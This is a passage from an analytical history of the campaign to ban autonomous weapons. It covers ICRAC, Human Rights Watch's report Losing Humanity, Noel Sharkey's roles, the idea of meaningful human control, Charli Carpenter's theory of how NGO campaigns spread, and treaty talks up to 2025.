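A bigger problem for the report is that Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the proposed ban. He had in mind a machine that acts for reasons of its own, but the report's definition also includes a simple gun that fires at anything warm. An officer who leaves such a gun beside a village knows what it will do and is plainly responsible. Weapons like this create no responsibility gap, so the case for banning them must rest on the danger to civilians.

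### What the report left out

The report's recommendations omit the parts of ICRAC's 2009 programme that first attracted the press. *Popular Science* headlined its story on the new group "No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space", according to the press archive on ICRAC's website. The recommendations also omit the limits on remotely controlled vehicles and a proposal in the Berlin statement to restrict armed robots below a minimum size.

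These measures were partly meant to keep relations between states stable, so that governments would be less likely to be drawn into wars they did not want. The Berlin signatories feared that armed robots would speed up fighting until people could no longer make responsible decisions. They also thought that a large advantage in robots would encourage forms of warfare that left the stronger state's own citizens less secure. They insisted that a country has no more right to send an unmanned aircraft into foreign territory than a piloted one.

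In March 2013, Sharkey discussed a confrontation on ICRAC's website that shows the kind of danger they meant. An Iranian fighter approached an American Predator drone, then turned away after a pilot in one of the two US fighters escorting the drone gave a verbal warning. The rules protecting civilians have little bearing on such an encounter. But if software had been deciding when to fire, the two countries could have started shooting before either government decided to.

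*Losing Humanity* focused on civilians, so it barely addressed weapons that never endanger them. Robot warships that attacked only other warships might comply with every rule on distinction and proportionality and still make a crisis more dangerous. Human Rights Watch and IHRC could have used this stability argument as another answer to Schmitt's example of the tanks in the desert. Gubrud thought that if harm to civilians were the main concern, it would justify regulating the weapons and introducing them slowly, but not banning them.

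Human Rights Watch and IHRC kept ICRAC's worry that robots make wars easier to start, though they presented it as another danger to civilians. Altmann continued to pursue the rest of ICRAC's agenda, and in the 2013 journal issue he argued for limits on remotely controlled vehicles as well as autonomous ones. He thought a complete ban on new armed uninhabited vehicles might even be in the leading military powers' long-term interests, but he did not expect one soon.

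Not everyone who supported ICRAC's aims supported a treaty. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had signed the Berlin statement, saw serious difficulties in defining autonomy and verifying what a robot could do. In the same issue, they proposed that the US president begin with an executive order limiting when American autonomous weapons could initiate lethal force. They hoped other countries would follow until a general legal principle emerged, without a long treaty negotiation.

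### How Sharkey's forecast aged

Sharkey expected humanlike artificial intelligence to remain science fiction for a century or more. That prediction helped Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer people who hoped that future robots would reason well enough to obey the laws of war. If such robots were a century away, governments had no reason to delay a ban and wait for them.

The forecast has held up poorly. By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems could hold long conversations, interpret images, write complex software with little supervision and solve research problems in mathematics. They still differ from people in many ways, so someone could defend the forecast by defining "humanlike" strictly. But the abilities most people had in mind in 2012 arrived in much less than a century.

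Some critics objected at the time to the report's confidence about what machines could never do. On the day of publication, a commenter named Mark, apparently Gubrud, wrote on Duck of Minerva that the report was full of "unsupported assertions" on the subject, and singled out the claim that even a robot with humanlike cognition could not understand humans. His objection looks stronger now that AI systems can often describe what the people in a scene are doing and why.

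None of this proves that an AI system would behave lawfully in battle. A model that can explain the proportionality rule may still misread a blurred thermal image of a woman running after her children. Enemies would try to deceive it, and it might have to work with a damaged sensor or without a connection to a large computer. Trials under those conditions would provide better evidence if they compared the system's mistakes with those of trained soldiers given the same information.

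Recent progress has also made Sparrow's argument more relevant. Modern AI systems are closer to the machine he imagined than the Phalanx was, because they learn much of their behaviour from data and their developers cannot predict everything they will do.

Sharkey's case for a ban also did not depend on his forecast being right. He worried about armies trusting machines that were not intelligent enough, and he titled a 2013 ICRAC post "Smart Robots? Perhaps not smart enough to be called stupid."

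### Source, reviewer and advocate

Sharkey supplied some of the report's evidence, checked its technical content and campaigned for its conclusion. ICRAC also took part in the October 2012 meeting where the NGOs agreed on a campaign. In March 2013, Sharkey asked engineers to help get the weapons banned in an article for the British magazine *The Engineer*. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* later wrote that he had helped launch the campaign, in a story about his debate with Arkin at a UN meeting of experts.

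The objection to having Sharkey review the report is that people are bad at finding mistakes in their own ideas. The distinction between automatic and autonomous machines and the forecast about humanlike AI both came from him, and both turned out to be weak points. A reviewer who did not share his views might have asked what happens when a Phalanx operates in crowded waters, or what evidence supported the forecast of a century. The report also called him a professor without mentioning ICRAC, which kept readers from seeing that he had a position to defend.

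Few roboticists in 2012 had studied these weapons closely, and those who had were likely to have taken a position. Arkin, the best-known alternative to Sharkey, had his own design to defend. Human Rights Watch and IHRC made their own position clear by subtitling the report *The Case against Killer Robots*. They cited Sharkey by name, so readers could look up his work, and they described Arkin's governor in some detail before rejecting it. Most of their legal argument rested on treaties and legal commentary, which lawyers could check without relying on Sharkey.

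His involvement is therefore a reason to check the technical claims more carefully, but not to dismiss the report. Human Rights Watch and IHRC could have answered most of the objection by identifying him as a founder of ICRAC and asking a second roboticist, from outside the campaign, to review the draft.

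## How ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 divided the work

Human Rights Watch, which published *Losing Humanity*, and ICRAC, its technical reviewer, already belonged to the same coalition when the report came out. On 19 October 2012, seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to campaign together against autonomous weapons. The coalition's history, *Our first year of campaigning*, lists them as ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative (which Jody Williams chaired) and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (best known for its work on nuclear disarmament).

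The seven formed a steering committee to run the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, a Japanese aid organisation, soon joined it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, became the campaign's first coordinator. The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013 with a statement titled *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013).

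### Who did what in London

The day before the launch, about 65 people from 30 groups met in Amnesty International's building to plan the campaign. Wareham's record of the conference shows who led each workshop and who reported back on it.

| Workshop | Led by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | Noel Sharkey (ICRAC), Richard Moyes (Article 36) | Moyes |
| Legal concerns | Bonnie Docherty (Human Rights Watch and IHRC), Kenny Pyetranker (IHRC student) | Docherty |
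| Moral and ethical questions | Peter Asaro (ICRAC), Miriam Struyk (IKV Pax Christi) | Asaro |
| Opposition to the ban | Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch), Thomas Nash (Article 36) | Nash |
| National campaigning | Paul Hannon (Mines Action Canada), Laura Boillot (Article 36) | Hannon |
| International outreach | Nash, Docherty | Nash |
| Messaging | Wareham (Human Rights Watch), Struyk | Wareham |
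| Research needs | Moyes, Goose | Moyes |

Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign and led on law and strategy. Goose set out a plan to build a wide coalition of NGOs, recruit a core group of friendly governments and involve the Red Cross. IHRC, the report's other publisher, attended only as an observer.

ICRAC supplied the scientists and philosophers. Sharkey explained the technology to the opening session and was coordinating a statement by scientists against the weapons, while Williams worked on a letter from Nobel Peace laureates. The academics needed the campaigners' help. Sharkey had spent years "shouting down a wind tunnel", and Asaro said ICRAC's founders had looked to the landmine treaty and concluded that they needed NGOs, but had only "a very sketchy idea of what NGOs were all about".

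Article 36's three representatives helped lead five of the eight workshops, as many as Human Rights Watch's staff did. ICRAC sent nine people and helped lead two. Moyes, of Article 36, drew up the research agenda, which included how to tell automatic weapons from autonomous ones, how much human control is enough and how inspectors could verify a ban. He also reported on the technical workshop he had run with Sharkey. The participants had agreed that people must control attacks, but not on where to draw the line, and they worried that drawing one anywhere would imply approval of whatever fell outside it.

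The roles also overlapped because Human Rights Watch recruited scientists itself, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology). The letter he received contained two arguments from *Losing Humanity*, the children with toy guns and the robot's lack of compassion. Russell suggested starting with a code of conduct under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

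### Carpenter's explanation

Established NGOs ignored ICRAC for about three years and then joined a campaign within months. Charli Carpenter's explanation is that a cause spreads when an organisation at the centre of a network of NGOs adopts it, because other groups follow that organisation and governments listen to it. She thinks its influence comes more from its ties to other organisations than from its own qualities, and that it chooses causes partly with those ties in mind.

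Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross are the central organisations on weapons issues. Carpenter's earlier research found that negotiations followed when they took up small arms, while the issue of depleted uranium, which they neglected, made no progress. When people in leading disarmament organisations were asked about autonomous weapons in 2009, one replied, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Carpenter recounts this in an extract from her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), on Duck of Minerva. She writes that as late as spring 2011, no NGO had formally put the weapons on its agenda. The president of the Red Cross raised the ethical issues later that year, and Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012.

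On the day the report appeared, Carpenter correctly predicted that killer robots would move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. Thirteen of the NGOs at the London conference had joined the campaign, and membership grew to 29 organisations by mid-May and 48 by November 2013.

Her account of the order of events is less reliable. Seven of the nine organisations on the steering committee had formed it a month before the report was published, but she writes in the extract that the nine joined within a month after the report. She repeated this in *The Politics of Advocacy*, for World Politics Review, and wrote on Duck of Minerva in 2014 that Human Rights Watch had launched the campaign with the report. Goose makes a more plausible claim in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, that the report started the first widespread public debate.

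Her theory could still be right despite the mistake. Human Rights Watch had been working on the subject since early 2012 and attended the October meeting, so its decision to take part could have brought in the other founders even though its report did not. However, some of them had taken up the issue first. Williams called for a ban in an article in April 2011, IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare the next month, and Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012. But they had not formed a coalition before Human Rights Watch joined.

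Williams's part in persuading Human Rights Watch fits the theory well. ICRAC's academics had been making similar arguments for years, but Williams had worked with the campaigners on landmines. A reader of Carpenter's blog suggested a simpler explanation, that disarmament groups had time for a new cause once they had won the treaty on cluster munitions. Carpenter replied that many factors mattered but that they often came down to relationships between issues and organisations. Her reply makes the theory harder to test, since almost any cause of a campaign's success can be described as a relationship. Carpenter was also a participant by then, attending the first UN expert meeting in May 2014 with Article 36's delegation.

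### Meaningful human control

Article 36's main contribution was the idea of meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* credits Moyes with coining the phrase. The idea was already in use at the London conference in 2013, where Moyes reported that involving a person guarantees nothing, because someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds little. Nash wanted campaigners to insist on "meaningful, accountable human control" over every individual attack and to make governments show how they would ensure it. Goose used similar language in his speech.

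A ban on a class of machines requires states to decide which machines belong to it, while a requirement of human control depends on what people know and can do when they use a weapon. They might need to know what it will attack, where and for how long it will operate, and whether they can stop it. A warship's crew might meet that standard when using a Phalanx gun in mid-ocean but not in a crowded strait. The duty falls on the crew and their government, so states don't have to decide whether the gun is automatic or autonomous. The same test applies to older weapons, and Carpenter pointed out that it raises questions about the sensor-fuzed munitions that armies already had.

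In a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch called a requirement for meaningful human control the "equivalent" of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That is roughly true of their use, since an attack without human control would break either rule. But under a control requirement alone, a state could still build thousands of guns with an automatic mode and promise never to switch it on. To stop that, a treaty would also have to restrict development and production, as Human Rights Watch had wanted since 2012.

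The other difficulty is that "meaningful" leaves more to argue about in each case. Mark Gubrud of ICRAC preferred to define autonomy instead, and in 2014 he recommended the US Department of Defense's definition, under which an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is simpler, but it covers missile defences that almost everyone wants to keep, so a ban based on it needs a list of exceptions, which meaningful human control avoids.

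### Was protecting civilians the right argument?

Not all of ICRAC's members liked Human Rights Watch's case. A commenter called "Mark" wrote under Carpenter's Duck of Minerva post of 19 November 2012 that the danger to civilians was "a weak foundation" for a ban. He was almost certainly Gubrud, whose essay of the same day makes the same arguments in much the same words. "Mark" expected campaigners to get stuck in disputes about the limits of AI. He thought the stronger argument was that people have a right not to be killed on the decision of a machine, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

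Gubrud's essay included this right in a set of new principles. Under these principles, people must decide on any use of violent force, even against another machine, and someone must be accountable for each decision. Gubrud argued that a commander could not accept responsibility in advance for attacks in circumstances nobody could fully anticipate, and called this "a mere pretense of responsibility". This argument is in tension with his earlier point that commanders already take similar risks with soldiers. But he made that point about existing law, and he admitted that his principles could not be derived from it. A government that did not share his moral intuition would therefore have little reason to accept them.

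Carpenter answered that experienced campaigners pick the part of an argument most likely to persuade a particular audience. Human Rights Watch's mandate also tied it to human rights and humanitarian law. She expected that other organisations would bring their own reasons and that the campaign's message would change over time.

The arguments soon shifted. Five months after *Losing Humanity* was published, Goose told campaigners in London that the moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions would be "the argument that carries the day". Participants in Asaro's workshop preferred an argument from human rights to one based on predicted casualties, and those in the legal workshop wanted to cover policing as well as war. Human Rights Watch took up both points in its 2014 report *Shaking the Foundations*, which dealt with police use of the weapons and with human dignity. The campaign's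 launch statement also warned of a destabilising robotic arms race, an ICRAC concern that *Losing Humanity* had mostly left out.

Gubrud did not get everything he wanted. "Mark" had said that a treaty should restrict drones too, but Wareham told the London conference that the campaign would not seek a ban on armed drones. Several groups there campaigned against drones, and she promised to be careful about how the campaign discussed drones.

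### Criticism of the landmine model

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made a broader criticism in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). Sauer was a member of ICRAC, so the criticism came partly from inside the coalition. They agreed that the campaign had put the weapons on the UN's agenda, but thought it relied too heavily on methods that had worked against other weapons.

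They compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. The Red Cross held four expert meetings on lasers between 1989 and 1991, and its message was easy to grasp because anyone can imagine going blind. Landmine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost limbs, and field hospitals supplied data on the injuries. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic wound, and there were no photographs of victims. An autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely controlled one, since autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It doesn't necessarily break the laws of war. The name "killer robots" attracted the press but made the problem sound like science fiction.

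Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with human dignity, as they had argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019), which cited Gubrud and Asaro. They also recommended asking for a duty of human control instead of a ban. The campaign had already begun to move in that direction in a 2019 paper on treaty elements. Better technology cannot refute the dignity argument, which is an advantage. But it is not obvious why being killed by an autonomous gun is a greater indignity than being killed by a shell that a soldier fired from miles away without seeing anyone, and critics of a ban can raise that objection.

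Their advice about where to negotiate is more doubtful. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states were discussing the weapons, usually decides by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Landmine campaigners had avoided this problem by leaving the CCW for separate talks led by Canada, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and produced a treaty in 14 months. Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was not ready to do the same, since only 30 members of the CCW supported a ban and no government had taken on Canada's role. They suggested staying and pressing for majority votes, which the CCW's rules might allow. However, states that benefited from consensus would have resisted the change, and outvoting them would not have made them join the resulting agreement.

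### From a preemptive ban to prohibitions and regulations

The talks had started well. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on the weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and only Britain openly opposed a ban. In November the CCW's 117 members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the next year. Campaigners applauded the decision because a single objection could have blocked the meeting.

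Three informal meetings followed, and then a formal group of government experts began work in 2017 with a mandate to discuss the weapons but not to negotiate a treaty. In its *Campaigners Kit* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described its goal as a preemptive ban and said this had not changed since the beginning.

By November 2022 Human Rights Watch had changed its demand and its preferred venue. Common Dreams (2022) reported that the group wanted states to negotiate through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN altogether, and quoted Wareham's call for a treaty to "prohibit & restrict" autonomous weapons. Brian Wood of Amnesty International had suggested the General Assembly at the London conference nine years earlier. It had also become hard to call a ban "preemptive", since Rosert and Sauer counted the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target, as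 a fully autonomous weapon already in service.

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. This replaces the single ban proposed in 2012 and is somewhat closer to Chris Jenks's proposal to concentrate on weapons designed to kill people. It also deals with missile defences more directly, since states could keep them subject to rules on their use.

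In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal talks in New York. Asaro spoke for ICRAC at those talks on 13 May 2025 (ICRAC, 2025), in a session on ethics, the subject he had led in London. Human Rights Watch and IHRC published *A Hazard to Human Rights* the same year. IHRC's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* summarises that report's finding that the weapons would violate rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and a legal remedy, among others. Docherty again presented the legal case, which now covered policing and border control as well as war.
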